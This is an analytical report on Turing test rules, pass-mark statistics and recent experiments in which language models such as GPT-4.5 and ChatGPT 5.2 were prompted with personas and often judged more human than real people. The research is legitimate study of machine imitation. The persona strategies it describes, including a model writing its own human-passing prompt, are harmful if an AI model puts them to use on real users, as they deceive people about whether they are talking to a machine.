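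An AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. The judges do not have to give scores, as long as their verdicts imply a rating. In Barnett's example, with five confederates, the AI passes if at least half of the judges pick a confederate as their best guess for the impostor, even if the rest all pick the AI. This is a mild pass mark for a test with such demanding conditions. Barnett set no minimum number of judges or confederates.

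The question resolves on the date when someone first publishes a credible document indicating that an AI has passed. If a company ran a successful test but kept it secret, the test would not affect the answer. Barnett did not ask for peer review. Metaculus's administrators judge whether the test was well designed and met the criteria, and they try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

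The administrators would therefore have to decide many things themselves, such as whether three judges are enough, whether the judges were experts, and whether a judge may use detection software, which Barnett neither allowed nor banned.

The biggest gap in the rules is that nobody is responsible for running the test for Barnett's question. The Long Now Foundation has agreed to hold a session for the wager in 2029, but Barnett's question depends on somebody volunteering to recruit a group of AI experts, keep them working for hours and publish the result. AI companies could easily afford to do this, but a company testing its own model would have a conflict of interest, which the administrators try to exclude. A machine capable of passing might therefore exist for years before anyone tested it.

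Manifold users have raised this problem. One asked when the tests would take place, and another replied that none seemed to be planned and that building such a deceptive AI would be neither wise nor easy. Someone else predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The 2025 experiments are some evidence against that prediction, since GPT-4.5 played a human character when the researchers told it to. But keeping up the pretence for two hours in front of experts may take special training, which developers have little commercial reason to provide.

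### Turing tests inside two other Metaculus questions

Metaculus also has two questions about general AI that each require a single system to meet four criteria, one of which is passing a Turing test.

One question is when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer questions on many academic subjects and solve programming problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria.

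The judges can use images and audio, whereas the wager allows only text. A judge could send a photograph and ask what is odd about it, or ask a candidate to hum a tune. In other respects the test is looser than Barnett's. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine, but neither they nor the confederates have to be experts. The test also has no numerical pass mark. The system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed.

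The Metaculus question could resolve without anyone putting a system through the test's two hours of hostile questioning. It can resolve by a demonstration, by a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

The other question has easier requirements, and Metaculus now calls its subject "weakly general" AI. An earlier version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires the system to reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver ...". The other requirements are a test of common-sense language understanding, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and an old Atari game. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can settle this question too, and the question's author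 and two experts vote on any dispute.

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 finals, which had four judges and four rounds of 25 minutes. In each round, each judge questioned one program and one human by text. Each program therefore faced 100 minutes of questioning in total, but no more than 25 minutes from any one judge, who was also talking to a human in that time.

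Accounts differ on how many judges a program had to fool to win the silver medal. The International Herald Tribune (2001) and *On the Loebner Silver Prize* both say half, but a former judge, in *Who's there?*, put it at three of the four. The organisers may have changed the rule between contests. Whoever settles the Metaculus question has to choose a version, and that choice would decide whether a machine that fooled exactly two of four judges passes.

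The judges' expertise is similarly uncertain. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* calls them experts, but the former judge sat with two computer scientists and the television presenter James May. Metaculus's administrators have said they interpret the requirement as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They based this on old transcripts, in which judges asked the chatbots to work out what a pronoun referred to, a known weakness of programs at the time. Their interpretation is stricter than a test with random members of the public, but much less strict than Barnett's demand that everyone be an expert.

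No machine can now win the medal itself, because the contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. Metaculus opened a question about the real medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, and resolved it as "ambiguous" about a month later, on 27 October 2021. The question on weakly general AI avoids this problem by requiring only a test of the same type, but people can disagree about what that type is.

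### The four tests compared

| | Kurzweil-Kapor wager | Metaculus question 11861 | Metaculus on the first general AI | Metaculus on weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two hours per interview | At least two consecutive hours with judges | Two hours | Not specified; 25 minutes per round in the Loebner finals |
| Judges | Three, with no required expertise | Any number, all experts on AI | Any number, with instructions to unmask the machine | Not specified; four in the Loebner finals |
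| Confederates | Three, unknown to the judges | Any number, all experts on AI | Number and expertise not specified | Not specified; four in the Loebner finals, one per round |
| Channel | Text | Any that permits natural language | Text, images and audio | Text in the Loebner finals |
| Pass rule | At least two judges call the machine human, and its median rank equals or beats those of at least two confederates | At least 50% of judges rate it more human than at least 20% of confederates | "Reliably" pass, but one demonstration is enough | Fool half the judges, or three of four by another account |
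| Who runs the test | The Long Now Foundation and the committee | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who decides | The judges' votes, with the foundation announcing the winner | Metaculus administrators | Resolution by demonstration, developers' statement, or a vote of the author and two experts | Resolution by demonstration or developers' statement, with a vote in disputes |

A single event could settle both the wager and Barnett's question if the Long Now committee chose AI experts as judges and confederates and told all of them to work against the machine. Metaculus's administrators would also have to accept a committee that includes both bettors or their representatives, though the two sides' opposing interests should offset each other. Barnett's pass mark is lower than the wager's ranking condition, so in any one trial of this kind, a machine that met the wager's condition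 would also meet his. A machine could also do well enough to resolve Barnett's question and still lose Kurzweil the bet.

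## Pass thresholds, chance and sample size

The wager and Barnett's question both have numerical pass marks, but their wording does not make it obvious how good a machine has to be to pass. If a machine were a perfect imitator, no judge could tell it from a person. Judges comparing it with real people could only guess, so it would be equally likely to rank first, last or anywhere in between.

### Half the judges and a fifth of the confederates

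In Barnett's test, the AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, 20% is one person, so the AI passes unless more than half of the judges rank it last of the six candidates. On average, one judge in six would rank a perfect imitator last, so an AI can pass even if judges rank it last three times as often as chance.

The rule's strictness varies with the number of confederates, because a machine can only outrank a whole number of people. With four confederates, 20% is 0.8 of a person, so the machine has to outrank one. With six, 20% is 1.2, so it has to outrank two.

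| Confederates | Number the machine must outrank | Judges who would count against a perfect imitator | Judges who may count against a passing machine | Allowed share divided by chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 in 7 | 1 in 2 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 in 11 | 1 in 2 | 2.75 |

The rule is strictest with a single confederate, because half the judges must then rate the machine as more human than that person. Increasing the number of confederates from one to five makes the test much easier to pass, but adding a sixth makes it harder again, so organisers could make a pass more likely by choosing five.

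A machine can also pass when there is clear evidence that judges can tell it from people. Suppose 12 judges each rank a machine and five human confederates, and six of them put the machine last. It passes because the other half ranked it above at least one confederate. But a perfect imitator would be ranked last by six or more judges less than 1% of the time.

A small panel of judges also gives a weak machine a better chance of passing. If each judge has a 70% chance of ranking the machine last of six, it has a 51% chance of passing with two judges, because only one of them needs to rank it higher. Its chance falls to 15% with ten judges and 5% with 20.

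Barnett's leniency is useful because a perfect imitator will often fail through bad luck if the pass mark equals its average score. With one confederate and an odd number of judges, it fails half the time, and adding judges does not help. With five confederates and three judges, it passes 93% of the time. Any fair pass mark must therefore be somewhat below a perfect imitator's average score, but Barnett's is far below it.

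Barnett lets judges express their verdicts as scores, which allows ties. A judge who gives every candidate the same score has not rated the machine more human than anyone, so a literal reading of the rule counts this judge against the machine, even though a perfect imitator should leave judges unable to see any difference. Organisers can avoid the problem by making judges rank the candidates without ties.

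### Two of three judges and a median rank

Kurzweil needs a machine to fool at least two of three judges. Suppose it fools each judge independently with probability *q*. It fools all three with probability *q*³ and exactly two with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*), so its chance of fooling at least two is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. For a machine that fools 30% of judges, the rate in Turing's prediction, that chance is 0.216.

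Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how to combine the trials in a session. With the minimum of three trials, the same machine would meet the verdict condition at least once about 52% of the time (1 − 0.784³), at least twice 12% of the time, and in all three trials 1% of the time. If Kurzweil used all three sessions he was allowed, and meeting the condition in one of the nine trials were enough, the chance would rise to 89%.

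These figures probably overstate the effect of repetition. The judges in a trial all talk to the same machine and the same confederates, so if one judge finds a confederate wooden, the others may too. If the same people also take part in every trial, later trials add little new information. In the extreme case where every trial repeats the first result, the chance of at least one success stays at 0.216.

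The machine must also meet the ranking condition, which requires its median rank to equal or beat those of at least two confederates. A rank of 4 is the most human. In this invented trial, judges 1 and 2 say the machine is human and judge 3 says it is not.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Confederate A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Confederate B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
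| Confederate C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The machine has fooled two judges but fails, because its median of 2 beats only confederate C. It would have passed if judge 1 had placed it just above confederate B instead of just below. B's ranks would then have been 2, 4 and 2, with a median of 2, and the machine's median would still have been 2. Ties count in the machine's favour here, so it would have matched B and beaten C.

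Even very good machines can often fail the ranking condition. If all three judges rank the four candidates at random, the machine meets the condition 9 times in 16. A perfect imitator would therefore fail about 44% of trials, even if every judge called it human. Its chance of passing all three trials of a session would be at most 18%, while its chance of passing at least one could be as high as 92%. How the committee combines trials could therefore affect the result more than a considerable improvement in the machine.

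### Judges who do no better than chance

Researchers often use a different pass mark, under which a machine passes if judges do no better than chance at telling it from a person. They usually check this with a significance test, which calculates how likely judges would be to do at least as well as they did if they were only guessing (the null hypothesis). If that probability is below 5%, researchers conclude that the judges can tell the difference; otherwise, the machine passes.

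In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) objected that psychology students learn very early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. A machine might pass because it is intelligent, or because the judge was not clever enough to ask revealing questions. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) similarly acknowledged that critics can answer any failure to find a difference by saying that the experimenters did not look hard enough. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result means only that there is no evidence of a difference, which can easily happen when a real difference exists but the study is too small to detect it.

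*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that in the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 with only minimal instructions won 32 of 76 games (42%) when the judges were paid participants recruited online. This was not significantly below 50%, but the results are consistent with any true win rate from about 31% to 53%, so the judges might have been quite good at spotting the machine. The same 42% win rate over 110 games would have been significantly below 50%. Jones and Bergen did not treat this version of the model as a robust pass, because it did significantly worse than chance with undergraduate judges.

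A small experiment therefore makes this kind of pass easier. If three judges each compare a machine with one human, guessing would lead all three to identify the machine one time in eight. Even a unanimous identification is therefore not significant at the 5% level, so no machine could fail a test with only three such judges.

Hayes and Ford also complained that an experiment designed to find no difference can only test for complete success. A man who seemed unfeminine in only 10% of what he said would almost always lose the original game. This criticism is fair when researchers report only a pass or a fail. It is less of a problem when they publish the win rate, because a rise from 20% to 40% shows progress even if both results count as failures.

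### Controls and margins

Experimenters can check that judges were paying attention by including a weak machine that they ought to catch. Under the rule in Jones, Rathi and colleagues' *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), a model passes only if the weak machine, ELIZA, does significantly worse than chance in the same experiment and the model does not. If ELIZA also does about as well as people, the judges may have been careless or the conversations too short, and the experiment provides little evidence about the better machine.

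Including ELIZA as a control helps, but it mostly rules out very bad experiments. At ELIZA's 23% win rate in the 2025 studies, 25 games would give researchers about an 80% probability of finding that it does worse than chance. For a machine with a true win rate of 40%, ten percentage points below chance, the probability would be only 15%, so an experiment that gets the expected result for ELIZA could easily miss a difference of this size.

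ELIZA would be an even weaker control in a strict test, because an AI expert could probably recognise it within a few replies. A better control might be a recent language model that earlier judges had identified as a machine in 60% or 65% of games. If the experts could not identify this model either, a pass by the model being tested would mean little.

Equivalence testing deals with the null result more directly. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm from a sample that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can instead choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the real difference is smaller. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting an upper and a lower limit in advance and running a separate test against each.

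An equivalence test for Turing test results might use win rates of 40% and 60% as its limits. Researchers would then have to show that the true win rate lies between these limits. This reverses the burden of proof, since a small or badly run experiment leaves too much uncertainty to show that. In Jones and Bergen's study, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, and counted as passing because 45% was not significantly below chance. It would not have passed an equivalence test with these limits, because the 90% confidence interval normally used for such a test runs from about 37% to 53%.

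*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) used equivalence testing in a Turing-style test based on programming work instead of conversations. In it, 71 people gave 852 verdicts on whether work came from real students or had been made up by an AI system. They were right 52.8% of the time, which was close to significantly better than guessing (p = 0.053). The result was still statistically equivalent to chance, because the equivalence margin extended to roughly 56% accuracy. The judges may well have done better than chance, but by less than the researchers had chosen to treat as important.

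The margin is a matter of judgement. In studies of back pain, researchers can use the change in score at which patients say they feel slightly better, about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Turing tests have no obvious equivalent. One option is to run games between two humans, tell the judges that one of them is a machine, and see how much win rates vary from person to person. If ordinary people range from 40% to 60%, failing a machine for scoring 45% would be unreasonable.

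Researchers also have to decide whether a machine can fail by doing too well. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform humans, so its best possible score is 50%. If judges pick the machine as the human in 73% of games, as they did with GPT-4.5, they can clearly distinguish it from people, even though they mistake which is which. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so judges might pick one real person over another just as often. Their reply is persuasive if the test is whether a machine can pass for human, which requires only a minimum score. The claim that judges cannot tell a machine from a person requires a maximum as well.

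### Three judges or a hundred and fifty

Even a good margin is of little use without enough games. If a machine's true win rate is 50%, the typical error in its measured rate after *n* games, called the standard error, is about 0.5/√*n*, or five percentage points for 100 games. A test should fail a perfect imitator, which wins 50% of games, no more than 5% of the time, and should have an 80% chance of catching a machine that wins only 40%. To meet both requirements, the gap between the two win rates has to be about 2.5 standard errors, roughly 1.6 for the first requirement and the rest for the second. Setting 2.5 × 0.5/√*n* equal to the gap of 0.1 gives about 156 games, and a more exact calculation gives 153.

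The number of games needed rises quickly as the gap between the two rates shrinks. Distinguishing 30% from 50% takes about 37 games, but distinguishing 45% from 50% takes over 600. An equivalence test with limits of 40% and 60% needs about 215 games for an 80% chance of success with a perfect imitator, and one with limits of 45% and 55% needs about 860.

Three verdicts are far fewer than any of these numbers. With three judges and one confederate each, a machine with a true win rate of 40% would win over at least two judges 35% of the time, and a perfect imitator would do so 50% of the time. An observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then put the chance of a perfect imitator at only 59%. The wager's long interviews make each verdict much better informed than one from a five-minute chat, but three verdicts still show little about a machine's success rate.

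The calculations also assume independent verdicts. A judge who has found a reliable trick will catch the machine repeatedly, so ten verdicts from one person give much less information than one verdict from each of ten people. The same problem arises when researchers test language models on groups of related questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity within each group. If 30 judges each play five games, and the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge is 0.2, their 150 verdicts contain about as much information as 83 independent ones.

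Jones and Bergen avoided most of this problem in their five-minute studies. Each participant judged four games but never judged the same system twice. But each participant was also a confederate in four games, so an unusually convincing or unconvincing person could still affect several results.

A strict test of this size would be expensive but feasible. 150 two-hour games would take 300 hours of the judges' time and 300 hours of the confederates' time. At $100 an hour for everyone, they would cost $60,000, which is little for an AI company. Finding the experts would probably be harder, particularly if each of them could judge the machine only once.

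### Decisions to make before the test

The number of judges should follow from the smallest difference that the organisers want to detect. The best number of confederates is less clear, because adding confederates makes each correct verdict much stronger evidence but also lengthens the test. Three judges who all pick the machine out of two candidates could plausibly be guessing, but three guessing judges would all pick it out of six only once in 216 times. With two-hour interviews, however, a judge needs 12 hours to question six candidates. In that time, each of ten judges could instead question three pairs, which would give 30 verdicts instead of ten, though each judge would meet the same machine three times.

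Organisers also have to decide what kind of answer judges give. Making judges choose between a machine and a human stops generous judges from calling everyone human, and means that random guesses would be right 50% of the time. Having judges rank the participants also shows how far behind the machine came, but organisers then have to decide how to treat ties and how many people the machine must outrank to pass.

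Incentives affect the statistics because the results don't distinguish a judge who guessed from one who was fooled. Suppose careful judges would choose the machine in 30% of games, but half of the judges are bored and answer at random. The overall win rate is then 40%, so the organisers need about four times as many games to show that it is below 50%. They could pay judges for each correct answer and confederates each time a judge recognises them as human. Jones and Bergen left the effect of incentives to future work.

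The organisers should publish the pass mark, the number of games, the analysis and the reasons for excluding participants before the test begins. This is called preregistration, and Jones and Bergen did it for their hypotheses. It matters a great deal when the organisers can see the results as they come in. If they could stop as soon as the machine had won at least half of its games so far, a machine with a true win rate of 40% would eventually reach that point 80% of the time, often in the first game.

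Choosing the best of several machines causes a similar problem. Judges tested five programs at the 2014 event in London. If each program could fool 25% of judges, a given program would have had a 20% chance of fooling at least ten of the 30 judges, as Goostman did, but the chance that at least one of the five would do so was about 67%. Jones and Bergen also tried out several systems, with five prompts and seven language models, but they did so in an exploratory study and then tested their choices in new games. Retesting removes the advantage that a lucky result gives a system during selection.

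Researchers often correct for repeated tests by requiring stronger evidence from each one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every comparison, not just those a user might want to report. If a machine passes a Turing test whenever judges do not do significantly better than chance, this correction makes things worse, because failure becomes harder to prove and more machines pass. In an equivalence test, the machine's supporters have to provide the evidence, so the correction makes passing harder, as intended.

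Barnett's question resolves on the first credible report of a pass by any AI, however many attempts come before it. If a machine has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, and different groups run ten such tests, there is a 65% chance that at least one group will report a pass. Failed tests may never be published, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) notes that people had claimed passes before Goostman's. A public list of planned tests would show how many attempts there had been. Organisers could also require a second pass with new judges and new confederates. A machine with a 10% chance each time would follow a first pass with a second only one time in ten.

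## How language models have done in controlled Turing tests

Since 2023, researchers have run Turing tests of language models ranging from a few dozen games to several million. Most conversations lasted only minutes, and few judges were experts. The results still show how well machines can imitate people and how much scores depend on the test's setup.

### One candidate at a time

Human or Not?, a 2023 online game in the two-party format with two-minute chats, was by far the largest of these tests. More than 1.5 million people had over 10 million conversations in its first month, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). To keep chats quick, the game made partners take turns and limited the length of each message and the time to write it. Its designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and had them leave some games early.

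Wellyanto and colleagues report that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot, so the bots passed as human 40% of the time. This is better than Turing predicted, but the players had less than half of the five minutes he allowed. Human partners passed as human much more often than the bots did, since players must have recognised them more than 68% of the time for the overall figure to reach 68%.

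Jones and Bergen's early studies of GPT-4 used the same format and show that a score near 50% can be misleading. In 2023, judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, but they identified real people as human in only 66%. In a later study, which Jones and Bergen summarise, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games and the newer GPT-4o in 77%. The researchers had told both models to adopt a particular character.

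Jones and Bergen think the three-party test is probably harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real person instead of a general idea of how people write, and knows that exactly one candidate is a machine.

A simple model gives an idea of how much harder it is. Suppose each candidate gives the judge an impression of humanness that varies from game to game along a bell curve, and the curves for people and machines have the same width. In a two-party test, the judge answers "human" whenever that impression is above a fixed level. Acceptance rates of 66% for people and 49.7% for GPT-4 then put the average impression people give 0.42 standard deviations above GPT-4's.

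In a three-party test, the judge picks whichever candidate makes the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions has √2 times the standard deviation of a single impression, so the machine wins with probability Φ(−0.42/√2), or about 38%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A machine that is judged human half the time when tested alone could therefore lose most of its three-party tests against real people.

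Older language models did worse in early three-party tests cited by Jones and Bergen, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen released their own three-party results as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them on 19 May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 paid workers from Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. They ran the undergraduate games first, then repeated the study on Prolific to see whether the results would hold with different people.

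Judges saw the two conversations side by side on a screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, and they wrote first in each. Everyone sent one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The machine's replies arrived after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages, so an instant answer would not give it away. After five minutes, or earlier if they felt ready, judges chose the candidate they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

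Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes, so a typical judge saw about four replies from each candidate. Hunsberger thought judges could get roughly the same number at the Reading event in 2014.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA. The three language models all received a basic prompt stating that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. The prompt also included the rules of the game, recent news, and facts the human participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses on offer that term.

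In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt, an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models because they had done best in the exploratory study.

| Machine | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific workers | Win rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
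| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more than 50% of the time, and so more often than they picked the real person. For Llama with the persona, this was true only on Prolific. A later version with 15-minute games and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5 gave broadly similar results.

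ELIZA, the control, beat a real person in 23% of its games. A judge who guesses at random picks the machine half the time, so if all of these wins came from guessing, 46% of the verdicts in ELIZA's games were guesses. The true share was probably lower, since some judges chose ELIZA because they thought it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

Random guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's score of 73%, because guessing moves scores towards 50%. It is a more plausible explanation for Llama's 56%, though judges from the same two groups were much better at telling ELIZA from a human.

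GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. General ability was therefore not enough to make a model convincing in these games.

All six machines did worse against the undergraduates than against the Prolific workers. Across all games, the undergraduates picked the right candidate 61% of the time and the Prolific workers 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have had an advantage because they share a campus and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in age and in how they were compensated, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The students still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in more than two thirds of its games.

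The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but Jones and Bergen argue that the model still deserves credit for the pass. They say that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model without needing the prompt. However, according to UC San Diego, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

For the wager and the Metaculus question, the matter is simpler, because neither set of rules forbids a carefully written persona.

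GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but the human confederates were not. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instructions. Without them, people sometimes write a stiff or formal reply that a judge mistakes for a machine's. Barnett's expert confederates would be better at avoiding such replies, so GPT-4.5 would probably score below 73% against them.

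### A newer model and better-acquainted judges

The newest model in a published test appears to be ChatGPT 5.2, which Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail and preregistered the hypothesis that judges would do better than chance, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language, and many Finns already use AI.

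Each judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared at the same time. The judge then guessed which was human and could ask another question. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. The model passed under the preregistered rule. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and three gave the lowest confidence rating, which the researchers counted as undecided.

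The result went against the researchers' own prediction, which makes the study more credible, but the sample was small. The model won 16 of the 33 decided games, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 33% to 65%. Segersven and Henttonen also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA in the experiment, so it is hard to tell a good imitation from poor judging. Some of the judging was poor, since many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and this misled them far more often than it helped.

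The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, with an instruction to write about the same amount. Segersven and Henttonen did this so that judges would have to rely on what the candidates said, but it removed a clue that judges would have in an ordinary chat. The researchers do not know how much difference this made.

These games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, much longer than Jones and Bergen's. But all participants were judges and confederates at once, so they spent part of that time answering someone else's questions, and the median judge asked only five. Such a judge has more time to think about each question, but learns about as little from the answers as one who asks five questions in five minutes.

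Segersven and Henttonen had the model write the persona. They described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model convincing. The persona was a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short and sometimes unfinished sentences, forgets details, dodges some questions, and avoids lists and constant friendly approval.

This is some evidence against Bergen's view that models cannot work out for themselves how to appear human. But it is only one prompt, and Jones and Bergen's similar persona had been public for more than a year, so the model may have learnt the approach from accounts of their experiment.

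Models do not pass in every setting. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test, from 2025, in which a model had to pass as a rock climber. Its answers had the right facts and slang but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

Wellyanto and colleagues made the imitation harder in a different way, by requiring the machine to pass as one of the researchers. The judges were 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues, and the machine could draw on ten years of the researcher's private messages. It won seven of 20 games against the real researcher. In ten other games, its opponent was a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and judges preferred the machine in seven.

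Neither result is significantly different from chance. With seven wins in 20 games, the machine's true win rate against the real person could be from about 18% to 57%. The game also made the machine harder to detect by giving the participants a topic to discuss, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Without a set topic, a friend could ask what the researcher gave them for their last birthday. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided this problem by requiring judges who do not know the confederates.

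### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October, was the largest study of 2026. It reports 72,191 tests in which 1,916 human judges tried to distinguish the responses of 636 people from those of 37 AI systems. The tests covered three language tasks (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three visual ones (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look).

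Many tests have been run, but most were much easier for the machine than a Turing test. Judges usually saw a single answer or a finished conversation and could not ask questions. A judge who sees only one word that a candidate associated with another has very little evidence of whether the candidate is a machine.

The conversation task is closest to Turing's game. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes conversations in which two partners, each either a person or a machine, sent 15 messages each. Judges who read these conversations recognised the human participants 66% of the time and the machines 47% of the time, an average of 57%. Judges who could not tell them apart at all would average 50%.

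A machine's score also depended on its partner. Judges took the chatbot BlenderBot for a human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI, but only 49% of the time when it talked to a person. Transcripts can therefore be misleading evidence, because a partner who makes few demands can make a machine look better than it is.

The researchers also built a phone app for live three-party tests, in which a judge could ask a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo 1, 5, 10 or 20 questions. The judges identified the machine every time. But a version of the same model had been harder to detect than most of the other models earlier, when judges only read finished conversations.

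The size of the gap between the two tests supports the idea that a judge who controls the conversation has a large advantage, although the tests also differed in other ways. Judges in the live games could compare the machine with a human and choose topics such as family, whereas the finished conversations were mostly about subjects like films and sport.

That advantage shrinks as models improve. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues report that judges no longer identified the machine every time when it was Llama-3-70B-Instruct with its safeguards disabled. Jones and Bergen's judges also chose their own questions, and they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

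In the Turing Hotel experiment, which Di Maio and colleagues described in March 2026, 17 people and 19 AI agents talked in online chat rooms. They met in groups of four for three minutes, without being told how many in the group were human. Everyone, including the machines, then had to name the humans.

The human judges were right 72% of the time. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. Someone guessing about three strangers would be right one time in eight, so by this standard the judges did very well.

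Their other figures make me less confident. Only half of the participants the judges called human were human, and the judges identified 66% of the actual humans. (The paper's text gives these two figures for spotting humans, but its chart caption gives them for spotting machines. I follow the text.) If the 72% instead refers to verdicts on individual participants, the figures imply that about 28% of those participants were human, so a judge who called everyone a machine would also have been right 72% of the time.

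The machines in the Turing Hotel were also weak by the standards of the other experiments. They ran on four open models with between about 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Jones and Bergen's Llama had 405 billion. People wrote an average of 5.3 words per message. The machines wrote messages more than three times as long and sent about 3.5 times as many. A machine that talks this much in a three-minute group chat is easy to notice, though better instructions might have fixed this.

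Speech also makes the imitation harder. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges in a spoken Turing test were right 73% of the time overall and 84% of the time when the conversation was between a person and a machine. An organiser who wanted a machine to pass Barnett's test would therefore do better to choose text.

### Machines as judges

Several of these studies also used machines as judges. In the Turing Hotel, AI agents were right 47% of the time, compared with 72% for people. The agents tended to mistake other machines for humans. In the spoken test, nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, well below the human judges.

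The machine judges in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study did better than people. Most were simple programs trained on examples of human and machine responses, whereas the human judges had no training. When the researchers gave people and programs the same number of examples in the visual tasks, people judged better in the colour estimation task, but the programs still did better in the other two.

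A general-purpose chatbot therefore seems a poor detector, but a small program trained for the job can work well. If Metaculus's administrators allowed detection software in Barnett's test, a judge could use a detector trained on the machine's earlier conversations to catch patterns that no person would notice.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses a fixed set of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games to compare how well language models tell people from machines. Like the human judges in the conversation task, the models read the conversations but cannot ask questions.

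### How close the tests came to a strict test

Barnett's three conditions are a useful standard for comparing the live tests.

| Test | Length | Who took part | How adversarial it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Not? | 2 minutes | Members of the public | Players tried to spot bots, but within tight limits on messages |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes, or 15 in the later version | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Both candidates competed to seem human, with no bonus for success |
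| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, with a median of five questions | Finnish volunteers, most of whom used language models | Judges could ask anything, with no bonus for success |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes | Friends and colleagues of the person imitated | Participants had to discuss a set topic |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 3 minutes | 17 people, 13 of them from computing | Open group chat in which everyone was also a judge |
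| Zhang and colleagues, live test | Up to 20 questions | Participants with randomly assigned roles | Judges chose the questions |

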